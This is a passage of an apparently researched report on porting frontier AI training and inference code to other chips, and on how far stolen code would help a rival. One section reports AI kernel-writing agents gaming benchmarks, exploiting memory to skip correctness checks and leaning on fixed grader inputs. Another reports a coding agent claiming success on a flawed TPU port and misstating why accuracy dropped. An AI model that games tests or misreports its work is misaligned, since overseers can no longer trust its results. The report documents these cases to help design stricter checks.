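| Pipeline parallelism | 15.0 s | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 5.9 s | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2 s | 0.2% |

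Tensor parallelism added a lot of overhead because memory was limited. A 910C contains two dies, which the software treats as separate devices with 64 GB each. Under a simple plan, fitting the model into this memory meant splitting each layer's matrices across four devices, which then had to combine their results many times per step. Devices also spent much of the pipeline time waiting because some stages had more work than others.

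The exchange between experts, which had dominated DeepSeek's planning for the H800, took less than 8% of kernel time because the CloudMatrix384's fast network had largely solved that problem. The institute therefore decided not to use DualPipeV, a version of DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule. DualPipeV would have hidden an exchange that already took little time, and it would have required each device to hold two pieces of the model, roughly doubling the memory for parameters and gradients. The devices were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 GB with a schedule that needed less memory. So one of the best-known ideas in DeepSeek's training software was of no use to this team, even though the model was DeepSeek's.

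The computation was inefficient too. Matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work that MFU counts, took only a third of the computing time. The slowest kernel computed gradients for V4's sparse attention, which relates each token to a selected part of the text. This kernel took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for only about a tenth of that. The chip spent most of the rest locating and moving data.

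Much of the remaining time went to very small operations. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, and 58% finished in under 20 microseconds. The chip converted data between number formats 40,063 times, which took 6% of the computing time. DeepSeek had combined most of V4's small operations into fused kernels, but the Ascend recipe still ran many of them one at a time in PyTorch, writing each result to main memory and reading it back for the next step.

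#### What the team changed

The institute's first changes were to the parallelism plan and the use of memory:

- It split the attention layers across two devices instead of four and left each expert whole, which reduced the traffic from tensor parallelism.
- It gave each pipeline stage several small pieces of the model instead of one large piece. Stages then receive work sooner and spend less time waiting.
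- It moved the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory. The software loads this data in chunks, fetching the next chunk while the chip updates the current one.
- It filled a pause before the exchange between experts. The chips cannot send tokens until they know how many each expert will receive, so they now use this time to compute the shared expert, which processes every token anyway.

The team then used an AI agent, AuraKernel, to speed up the largest kernels, and replaced long chains of small operations with fused kernels written in AscendC, Huawei's language for Ascend kernels. For example, fusing SwiGLU, a function that V4 applies inside its experts, cut its forward pass from 5,376 operations and 1.48 seconds per step to 896 operations and 0.17 seconds. Across the seven parts of the model that the team fused, the time fell from 10.2 seconds to 3.5, which saved roughly a sixth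 of the about 40 seconds of computing time in the profiled step.

Some of the slow kernels were written in Triton, a tile language. The Triton kernel for RMSNorm was portable but slow. It gave correct results on Ascend but took 2,307 microseconds, compared with 309 for a new version in AscendC. The Triton kernel divided its work into 4,096 blocks, as a programmer might for a GPU. The new version used 48 blocks, one for each vector core on a die, and each core processed several rows at a time.

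#### What the gap means in chip-hours

The number of chip-hours for a fixed amount of training is inversely proportional to MFU, so the original recipe needs 34.22 ÷ 11.67 = 2.93 times as many as the optimised system. If the optimised system took 10 days on 1,000 chips (240,000 chip-hours), the original recipe would take 29 days on the same chips (about 704,000 chip-hours). To finish in 10 days, the original recipe would need more than 2,900 chips, even if efficiency did not fall further on the larger cluster.

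The gap would matter more in a long pre-training run. If LongCat's training takes 33 days on 50,000 chips at an MFU of 30%, it would take about 85 days at 11.67%. A rival that could not tune its code would need its cluster for another seven weeks.

Better software cannot make up for the Ascend chips' slower hardware. Cunningham estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as an Ascend 910C or a 950DT (the version of the 950 with faster memory), even when the Ascend software is well tuned.

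A thief could probably use public code to get a port working at about the baseline's level. Getting from 12% to 34% took a team that understood both the model and the chip and had Huawei as a partner. The institute has described its methods, so another team could build on them. But many of the fused kernels are specific to V4, and a thief with code for another model would have to find and fix that model's bottlenecks.

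#### Why this was an easier test than pre-training

Post-training raised V4-Pro's average score on four operations research benchmarks from 70.16% to 77.33%, which suggests that the gradients were broadly correct. However, post-training is short and starts from a working model, so it can succeed despite faults that would ruin a pre-training run.

The institute's main stability test trained the smaller V4-Flash on 128 Ascend devices for 800 steps, without skipping a step or producing an invalid number. Each step covered 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole test used at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion, more than 17,000 times as many. DeepSeek's FP8 scaling test diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens, and Ant's team found faults that only mattered after many steps. Neither problem would necessarily have appeared in a test this short.

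### Trouble in serving models

A laboratory also has to run its model on the new chips to evaluate it and, for reinforcement learning, to generate large numbers of answers. Yu's July 2026 field study describes running inference on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Besides writing the twelve patches, Yu had to turn off several features that normally speed up inference, including a fused kernel for sending tokens to experts and a form of parallelism that splits long texts, because the multimodal model did not work correctly with them.

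The system also crashed under sustained load when kernels tried to access out-of-range memory addresses. The error messages contained little more than numerical codes, so finding the cause was almost impossible. Yu instead set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had failed.

With the text model, the server could handle about four streams of requests at once. With six streams, the queue filled up, more requests failed, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Some defects appeared only after the server had started successfully. The software's warm-up test ran different code from real requests, so it missed a defect that crashed the software on the first user's question.

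The study covers a single server, one release line of inference software and two unusually demanding models. Both models eventually worked, and Yu expects later versions of the software to fix several of the defects. Yu's main conclusion is that engineers' time, not the price of the hardware, makes up most of the cost of such a system. A thief who has the chips but few people who know them would therefore be at a disadvantage.

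### An estimate of the extra cost

The most widely repeated estimate of how much time and money switching takes comes from a South China Morning Post article of 10 August 2026, *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). That would add at least four weeks to a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 57 days.

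This is one person's estimate, and it does not separate engineering from computing. The results from Shenzhen suggest it could be much too low for a team that cannot tune its software. The untuned recipe needed 193% more chip-hours than the tuned one, not counting engineering time or the difference between Ascend and Nvidia chips. The 50% estimate seems more plausible for a well-staffed laboratory that spreads the cost of porting over several models.

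Most leading Chinese developers have so far preferred to avoid the work of moving training to Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. An analyst at the research firm Omdia also told China Money Network in November 2026 that Chinese companies were still training on Nvidia's best chips. These choices are only indirect evidence of how hard it is to move code, because Nvidia's faster chips are a reason to stay even when porting would be easy.

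### DeepSeek publishes code for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six code projects. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists them as TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, TileKernels, FlashMLA (DeepSeek's library of attention kernels) and DeepSelect.

This release makes some of DeepSeek's earlier code much easier to reuse. Anyone who wanted DeepGEMM or DeepEP on Ascend previously had to write a replacement, and DeepSeek has now done part of that work and released it for free. If a stolen program calls these libraries, an engineer may be able to substitute the Ascend versions, provided that they offer the same functions. The release would help less with code stolen from a laboratory that wrote its own libraries, though the thief could still study DeepSeek's kernels as examples of how to program the chip well.

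Shan and Patel explain the release as a trade. DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove that its chips can train and run the best models. They describe Huawei's software as mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience and Epoch AI's description. The difference may be partly because Shan and Patel tested the new Ascend 950PR, while Yu used the older 910 and software from before DeepSeek's release.

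In December 2026, DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, its production code for inference on Ascend. It should help with the kind of problems Yu encountered, but it does not include a training system.

DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Ascend chips, after reportedly failing with R2. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a 3 November report by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several unnamed industry sources. The article does not specify which generation of Ascend DeepSeek would use. The 950 would be the natural choice because it supports FP8, which would let DeepSeek keep more of its existing recipe. DeepSeek would also have the Ascend kernels it has now published and more experience with the chips than it had in 2025.

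## What does it take to keep training code running on several kinds of chip?

A laboratory that moves its training code to a new chip can stop maintaining the old version once the new one works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use or plan to use chips from several makers at once, to get enough computing power and to depend less on any one supplier. They therefore have to keep their models running on all of those chips. But code that already runs on several kinds of chip may also be useful to more thieves.

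### Which companies use several kinds of chip

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest case of a company using several kinds of chip. In October 2025, it described a strategy based on "three chip platforms": Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. It called Amazon its primary training partner. Their joint cluster, Project Rainier, had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "We train and run Claude on a range of AI hardware", listing the same three. It is unclear from that sentence whether Anthropic uses each of them for both training and running Claude.

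Less is public about OpenAI and Meta. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Hugging Face analysis, cites public reports linking OpenAI to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model. Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s and now serves some models on TPUs.

All three companies also plan to use AMD's GPUs on a large scale. In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic, which already used its MI355X, would install up to 2 gigawatts of the newer MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027. Wccftech and Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership* report that OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to take 6 gigawatts, with the first deployments due in the second half of 2026. Meta will start with a custom version of the MI450. These agreements don't show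 that any company's training code already runs well on AMD's GPUs.

Most of what these companies have published about their code for different chips is about serving models rather than training them, though serving may account for less than half of their computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

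### How the code is organised

Training code that runs on several kinds of chip usually has one upper layer for all of them and a separate set of kernels for each. Apple's AXLearn follows this design. Anthropic has not published its code, so outsiders don't know how much of it runs on all its chips.

Engineers test the kernels by giving each version the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Chips add numbers in different orders, so engineers have to allow for small differences by choosing a tolerance. Neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by up to 0.8%, and two correct kernels can easily disagree by that much. But a test that allows for this will also accept a faulty kernel that makes every result 0.5% too large. Engineers therefore also have to test the whole model over a long training run, because Ant's Ling team found that some faults mattered only after many steps.

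Anthropic also has a "proprietary orchestration layer", which decides what work to run on which chips. The company told investors in its prospectus that this layer took "years of significant investment to build" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Like other cluster services, the layer may be missing from a copy of the training code.

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that preparing a new platform for inference usually takes 6 to 12 months (IT之家, *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战*, 2026), but its Claude Mythos Preview model reportedly got another model working on AMD's MI355X in about three days (Downing, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had described similar work in July, in which one engineer left Claude to do the job over a weekend and came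 back on Monday to a chart of steadily rising performance (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*).

The three days and the 6 to 12 months are for different jobs. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) says that Claude brought prompt processing for one internal model to a usable speed. Prompt processing is the part of inference in which a model reads the user's text before answering. Training also needs gradients, an optimizer and communication among thousands of chips. Claude could probably also consult versions of the software that already worked on other chips. Still, the result suggests that supporting another kind of chip now takes engineers much less time. Meta has also built an AI system, KernelEvolve, to write kernels for its different chips.

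### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic was then serving Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and had what it called "strict equivalence standards" for the different versions (InfoQ, 2025).

The first fault misrouted some requests to servers set up for longer texts. At its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Because it was a routing mistake, it is weak evidence of how hard it is to support several kinds of chip. The other two faults occurred only on TPUs.

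One of the faults described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* began on 25 August with a wrong setting on TPU servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which led to Thai and Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The fault lasted until 28 August for two models and until 2 September for a third.

The last fault came from a precision mismatch that Anthropic had first noticed in December 2024. To choose the next token, a language model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks from the most probable ones. Claude calculated these probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but a TPU's vector unit works in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then give different results for which token was the most probable.

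A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.2502. A step that works in 32 bits records 0.2502 as the highest value. A later step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, which rounds 0.2502 to 0.25. The most probable token is now below the threshold, so the software discards it. Anthropic saw its TPU version occasionally drop the most probable token even when the settings required it to choose that token every time.

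Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault. An operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens without sorting them all exactly, sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault was intermittent, so it was hard to reproduce, and it affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. Anthropic switched to exact top-k with higher precision and worked with Google's XLA team on the compiler.

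Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had found the causes, two and a half weeks after the TPU faults began. Anthropic's engineers knew the code, had working versions on two other kinds of chip and could call on the people who wrote the compiler. A thief with the same fault might have the versions for other chips, but would not know the code as well or have access to the compiler's developers.

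These faults made some answers worse but did not stop the service, so they are evidence that supporting several kinds of chip takes continuing but manageable work. They occurred in serving, but a similar fault could harm reinforcement learning, because the model would learn from wrongly chosen tokens.

### A measure of performance portability

"Portable" can mean anything from running at all to running at full speed. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, proposed a measure that combines the two. For a set of platforms, it is the harmonic mean of the program's efficiency on each of them:

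performance portability = number of platforms ÷ (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … )

Here e₁ is the program's efficiency on the first platform, and so on. If the program fails on any platform in the set, the score is zero.

Efficiency can mean the share of a chip's peak rate that the program achieves, which is close to MFU. It can also mean the program's speed as a share of the best speed anyone has achieved for the same problem on that platform. Pennycook and colleagues illustrate the second kind with an imaginary program on five platforms:

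| Platform | Program's time | Best known time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 s | 25 s | 100% |
| B | 12.5 s | 10 s | 80% |
| C | 25 s | 12.5 s | 50% |
| D | Does not run | 6 s | 0% |
| E | 5 s | 1 s | 20% |

For A, B and C, the score is 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.5) = 3 ÷ 4.25, or 70.6%. Adding E lowers it to 4 ÷ 9.25, or 43.2%, because others have solved the problem five times as fast on E, even though the program finishes sooner there than on any other platform. The ordinary average of the four efficiencies is 62.5%. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the platforms where the program does badly. Adding D reduces the score to zero.

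In Apple's tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, AXLearn reached an MFU of 40% on H100s, 68% on TPUs and 25% on Trainium2. Its score across the three chips is therefore 3 ÷ (1/0.40 + 1/0.68 + 1/0.25), or 37.6%. Nvidia's Megatron-LM was faster on the H100s but scores zero for the set because it doesn't run on the other two. AXLearn would also score zero if the set included a chip it didn't support.

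The score depends heavily on the definition of efficiency. *Portability Efficiency Approach for Calculating Performance Portability* (2024) criticises comparisons with the best observed speed and prefers the arithmetic mean. Apple's results show one problem with such comparisons. Only AXLearn ran on Trainium2 in the tests, so its speed there was the best observed and would count as 100% efficient, although it used only a quarter of the chip's peak rate.

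The measure also deliberately leaves out the work needed to reach a given score. Pennycook and colleagues treat two source codes as the same application if they solve the same problem accurately enough. A laboratory that hand-writes kernels for each of three chips can therefore score as well as one with a single program that compiles for all three. The single program would usually be more useful to a thief who has a fourth kind of chip.

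### What developers disclose about their chips

Outsiders can rarely calculate such a score for a leading laboratory, because they seldom know which chips its code supports. Ríos and colleagues looked for clues about training hardware in the descriptions, papers and code pages of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in May 2026. They treated strong clues, such as a mention of CUDA, as conclusive and used a language model to assess weaker ones.

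Of 3,876 models, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and at least 40% gave no sign of any chip. Among well-known laboratories, only Zhipu mentioned Huawei's Ascend in its training documents. The method is limited because a mention of CUDA shows that some of the code was written for Nvidia's chips, but not necessarily that the whole training run used them. Companies that keep their models closed seem to disclose no more about their hardware. A database from the research group Epoch AI gives the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models, and not all of those entries were reported by the developers.

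Ríos and colleagues also collected evidence that a model can behave differently on hardware other than the kind it was trained on. One study they cite found differences of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length, partly because of the hardware. In another comparison, the accuracy of the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on difficult science questions ranged from about 0% to 85%, depending on which company served it. A score near zero probably comes from a broken set-up rather than from rounding, but someone testing a port would see only the low score and still have to find out whether the kernels, the serving software or the settings caused it.

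### Does portable code help a thief?

When a laboratory makes its code run on more kinds of chip for commercial reasons, more rivals can use a stolen copy. Someone with AMD GPUs, for example, could use the AMD kernels. The direct benefit to thieves is fairly small in Anthropic's case, because most rivals can get TPUs and Trainium chips only through Google, Amazon or a few partners, and many thieves could already use code written only for Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic has not named Huawei's Ascend among its chips.

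A thief with Ascend chips would benefit indirectly. The boundary between the shared layer and the kernels shows which operations a new chip has to provide, and the thief could start from the existing kernel closest to what Ascend requires. A TPU kernel that sets out how to move blocks of data may be a better model than a CUDA kernel that organises thousands of threads.

The tests may be even more useful to a thief. A laboratory that uses several kinds of chip needs tests that compare the chips' outputs, and it may store correct results with those tests. A thief who ports the code to another chip could check its outputs against these results to find errors that produce no warning.

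The counter-argument is that each added platform brings code that only its owners can maintain. Someone who stole Anthropic's TPU code in early 2025 would have got the December workaround with it, perhaps without knowing what it was for. Even Anthropic's engineers removed it without realising that it was hiding a second fault. Compilers and drivers also change, and the thief would not get the owner's fixes for those changes.

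This argument applies most to a rival that wants to use many kinds of chip or keep the code up to date for years. A thief who has one kind of chip can delete the code for the others and keep using a compiler version that works. Portability therefore probably makes stolen code more useful overall, at least to someone with competent engineers. A laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping each chip's kernels and tests in a separate repository with its own access rules, but anyone who changes the shared layer would still need to run all the tests.

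## How well can AI systems translate kernels from one chip to another?

Rewriting a kernel by hand for a new chip takes an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's account of its kernel-writing system. AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and act on the results, now do much of this work in hours. They can write most ordinary kernels correctly, even for chips with little public code. They are less reliable with large fused kernels and with whole training programs.

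### How a kernel-writing agent works

A typical agent works in a loop:

1. It reads a description of the operation, usually a few lines of PyTorch, and writes a kernel for the new chip.
2. It compiles the kernel. If the compiler reports an error, the agent reads the message and corrects the code.
3. It runs the kernel and a trusted version of the operation on the same inputs, and compares the outputs.
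4. If the outputs agree within a tolerance, it times the kernel.
5. It uses the timings to choose the next change, and repeats the loop until it finds no more improvements or runs out of budget.

AuraKernel, the agent that the Shenzhen institute used on DeepSeek-V4's kernels, adds rules to this loop. According to *SLAI T-Rex*, the agent cannot edit the correctness test, and it keeps a new version of a kernel only if it runs at least 2% faster, because a smaller gain could be measurement noise. When a series of changes stops helping, AuraKernel goes back to an earlier working version and tries something else.

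Most tests of such agents give them only a description of the operation. Someone porting stolen code would also have the original kernel, which shows how its author divided the work and which steps they combined. The tests may therefore understate how well agents can translate, although a kernel structured for a GPU could also mislead an agent writing for Ascend.

### Why chips with few public examples are harder

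KernelBench, an early test from 2025 built around Nvidia GPUs, has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and whole models. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 285 tasks and added Huawei's Ascend 910B and Google's TPU. Each model had one attempt per task and received a simple example kernel in the target language. The table shows the share of correct kernels.

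| Model | CUDA on an Nvidia GPU | AscendC on Ascend | Pallas on a TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training data, since the internet has plenty of CUDA code but little AscendC or Pallas. The errors support this explanation. About three quarters of the failed Ascend compilations gave an error message about a function or other code element that did not exist. In one case, a model wrote a call to `AscendC::Softmax`, a plausible name for a function that Huawei never wrote.

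AscendC also requires more from whoever writes the kernel. According to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), an Ascend operation consists of two programs. One runs on the server's ordinary processor and determines how to divide the data, and the other runs on the chip and does the calculation. An agent has to write both and keep them consistent.

A more relevant example helped considerably. The standard example added two lists of numbers, and with it no model solved any of the Ascend matrix multiplication tasks. When Wen and colleagues gave three of the models a matrix multiplication example instead, those models solved 24% to 35% of the tasks. This suggests the models could often program the chip once they had the right information about it.

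Newer models alone did not close the gap. *From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a test of single operations in which GPT-5.2 got 92% right in CUDA but only 14% in AscendC.

### Giving the agent what it lacks

*AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) deals with the shortage of examples by introducing a small intermediate language that resembles Triton but reflects how an Ascend chip works. A program in this language specifies how to divide the data among the cores, which buffers to use, and when to copy data in, compute and copy results out. It leaves out details such as the rule that data must start at multiples of 32 bytes. The model first writes the kernel in this language, following expert-written examples of similar operations. It then translates the program into AscendC in up to four steps, compiling after each one and correcting any errors.

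On 52 kernels, this method got 90.4% right, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had got 13.0% right by writing AscendC directly. Only 46.2% of the kernels were at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on the same chip. The test excluded matrix multiplication and convolution, which use Ascend's cube unit and require a different style of programming. This is a serious gap for training because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

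AscendCraft also generated two kernels for a new DeepSeek model design that no benchmark covered. Both were correct on the first attempt and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as plain PyTorch. An experienced developer working with a language model then raised these speedups to 15.9 and 7.2 times within a day.

Fan and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, used an agent called SAGE that learns from its own attempts. SAGE keeps notes on what it has tried and looks up relevant ones for each new kernel. It must record which notes it used, so that a success raises only those notes' ratings. When a note has helped with several operations, SAGE turns it into a short rule that it always keeps in view.

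SAGE ran on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, with up to 30 rounds of revision per operation. It solved 84 of 88 operations (95%) on the Ascend 910C, and 87% of its correct kernels were faster than the versions in TorchNPU. A rival in China could therefore do this work without access to an American model. GLM-5.2 solved 42% of the operations without notes from earlier tasks and 59% with a fixed library of notes. Its notes also helped another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 73% of the operations with them and 65% with its own.

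Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Experience* that learning from experience has limits, because an agent rarely tries a technique it has never come across. Their own agent searches Huawei's documentation and public code at every step.

Meta had to supply this kind of knowledge itself. Its MTIA chips are proprietary, so public training data contains little about how to program them. *KernelEvolve* describes a database of the chips' rules and limits, which the agent consults while writing kernels. Meta reports that the system solved all 250 KernelBench tasks and wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of the Nvidia, AMD and MTIA platforms. Meta built KernelEvolve for recommendation models, so these results are weaker evidence about the kernels used to train large language models.

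An agent can also gather the knowledge itself. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a 12-day contest to speed up three kernels on RNGD, a recent and sparsely documented chip from FuriosaAI. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, up to 36 at once, summarised the manual, measured the chip with small test programs and collected 141 rules about what the compiler accepts.

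The final kernels took 1.11 to 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights, and the entry came 7th of 79 on the public leaderboard. However, these kernels run inference one token at a time, and most of that time is spent moving the weights. Training kernels handle many tokens at once, which makes it harder to use the arithmetic units well.

### One test on six platforms

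*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same 110 PyTorch operations across six hardware platforms. The agents wrote every kernel in Triton, so the language stayed the same while the chip and its compiler changed. Two of the manufacturers took part anonymously. The table shows speed relative to each platform's own version of the operation.

| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed of its correct kernels | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct |
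|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86× | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80× | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87× | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83× | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18× | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89× | 59% |

A strong general agent wrote mostly correct kernels for every chip tested. AutoKernel, which specialises in kernels but ran on a different model, did much worse on other chips than on Nvidia's. Some of the problems came from the platforms themselves. For example, the compiler for Iluvatar's chips sometimes hung or crashed.

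Correct kernels could still be slow. On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the built-in versions. The extra work of writing kernels for non-Nvidia platforms was small by comparison. Claude Code needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on those platforms as on Nvidia, and even on Platform A it spent only about 10 minutes per operation.

Specialised kernels were harder. On an Nvidia GPU, Claude Code solved 92% of the PyTorch operations but only 68% of a set of 50 from vLLM, a public engine for running models. Four strong combinations of agent and model all failed on the same 13 of those 50, which included operations for attention and mixtures of experts. A laboratory's private kernels are probably more like the vLLM operations than like standard PyTorch ones.

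AuraKernel's results also show that complex kernels are harder to improve. It made the gradient kernel for V4's sparse attention up to 1.24 times as fast, compared with an average of 2.06 times for 14 simpler operations. The faster gradient kernel saved about 3% of the computing time, much less than the team saved by fusing small operations. In all these cases, AuraKernel started from a working Ascend kernel, so it was tuning code rather than translating it.

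Fan and colleagues tested SAGE on 16 more complex operations, many of them fused. It solved 11 with GLM-5.2 and 13 with the newer GLM-5.3. They say their study doesn't cover the longer work of writing very large fused kernels. DeepSeek's kernel that combines the exchange between experts with their computation is an example of such a kernel.

### Passing a test without doing the work

An agent scored on speed may find a way to raise its score without writing a better kernel. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2025. Chun notes that the system found a memory exploit that let some kernels skip the correctness check. Such exploits are possible when, for example, a test program leaves the right answer in memory, where a kernel can read it instead of computing it.

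The agents in Chun's contest also proposed shortcuts. The grader used fixed inputs that every team could know in advance, and some of the kernels relied on properties of those inputs. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first and banned them later. In a training run, a kernel like this would give wrong results as soon as the data changed.

Test designers have responded with stricter checks. Zang and colleagues run each program twice, once with the kernel being tested and once with a kernel that does nothing. If the output is the same, the tested kernel did not produce it. Their checks caught 43 attempted shortcuts among the kernels that models wrote without an agent loop.

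A kernel that doesn't exploit the test can also pass it and still be wrong for other inputs. Zang and colleagues therefore test each operation with many combinations of shape, number format and memory layout, and require correct results for all of them. Porting a particular training run is easier because most of its shapes are fixed, so an engineer can test exactly those. Some shapes still vary, such as those in mixture-of-experts models, where the number of tokens per expert changes at every step.

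MultiKernelBench tests each kernel on five random inputs and accepts an error of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. A kernel that returned 0 where the right answer was 0.005 would pass. Many gradients are smaller than 0.005, so a training kernel needs a stricter test.

### From single kernels to whole training programs

A working training program needs more than correct kernels. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used agents to move whole programs from H100s to Ascend 910Cs. Its main test came from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as quickly as possible. The table gives times for one entry.

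| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, with PyTorch's compiler | 128 s |
| H100, without the compiler | 338 s |
| First working port to Ascend | 563 s |
| Ascend, after 12 hours of tuning by a general coding agent | 419 s |
| Ascend, after 12 hours of tuning by TrainBridge | 283 s |

TrainBridge compares the GPU program before and after PyTorch's compiler optimises it, notes which operations the compiler merged or removed, and looks for the same waste in the Ascend program. In a separate comparison, an agent given only Ascend timings reached 334 seconds, and one also given the GPU evidence reached 285 seconds. The original GPU program is therefore valuable even when little of its low-level code can run on the new chip.

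Across 27 entries in the contest, the first ports took on average 4.0 times as long as the GPU versions, and the tuned ports took 2.0 times as long. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak rate, which would account for a factor of only 1.3. The rest comes from software and from other differences between the chips. All these programs ran on eight chips or fewer, so the agents did not have to handle networking between servers.

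In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten PyTorch research projects to TPUs. The XLA compiler generated most of the kernels, and the agent changed the code around them. Eight of the ten ports preserved the original project's key result, for $2 to $23 each in model fees. The ports took 70 attempts; 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average.

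One port worked on a single TPU chip but not on four. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy was 84.89% instead of 86.53%. The probable cause was a difference in gradient clipping, which limits the size of a gradient. The program clipped the gradient for the whole batch on the GPU, but on four TPU chips a software library clipped each chip's gradient before averaging the results.

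Suppose the limit is 1 and the four chips have gradients of 4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in the same direction. Their average is 1.3, which clipping reduces to 1. If each chip clips first, the average is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.55, so the model learns from a gradient just over half the correct size. When the researchers asked about the lower accuracy, the agent attributed it to the TPU's 16-bit arithmetic, but the single-chip run used the same arithmetic and matched the GPU. In this test, Sun and colleagues had not required the agent to compare its results with the GPU run before the full training. That comparison might have exposed the fault.

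### Which part of lock-in remains

Agents have improved quickly at writing kernels for unfamiliar chips. In mid-2025, no model in MultiKernelBench got more than 2.5% of the Ascend kernels right at the first attempt. By September 2026, SAGE was solving 95% of a different set with repeated attempts. The two tests differ too much to calculate a rate of progress, and much of the gain came from repeated attempts and the use of notes. But models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they will probably soon handle many of the fused kernels that the agents failed to write in these tests.

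AI agents are well suited to translating kernels because they can compile each attempt, check it for correctness and time it within minutes. AI has therefore removed much of the lock-in created by the labour of rewriting ordinary kernels, at least for a rival that has the new chip and a trusted version of each operation to test against. Stolen code would often include such versions.

Feedback is much slower for faults that appear only on thousands of chips or after hundreds of billions of tokens. An agent can suggest causes, but testing each one may take up a large part of the cluster for days. Agents also cannot add a number format or a fast network that a chip lacks. These sources of lock-in will last longer than the need to rewrite kernels.

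Better agents also make stolen kernels less valuable, since a rival can use such agents to write its own kernels from public descriptions. The training recipe, test results and logs of earlier runs are harder to replace this way, because the laboratory needed large amounts of computing to produce them.

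## What did the Soviet Union gain by copying IBM's hardware to run Western software?

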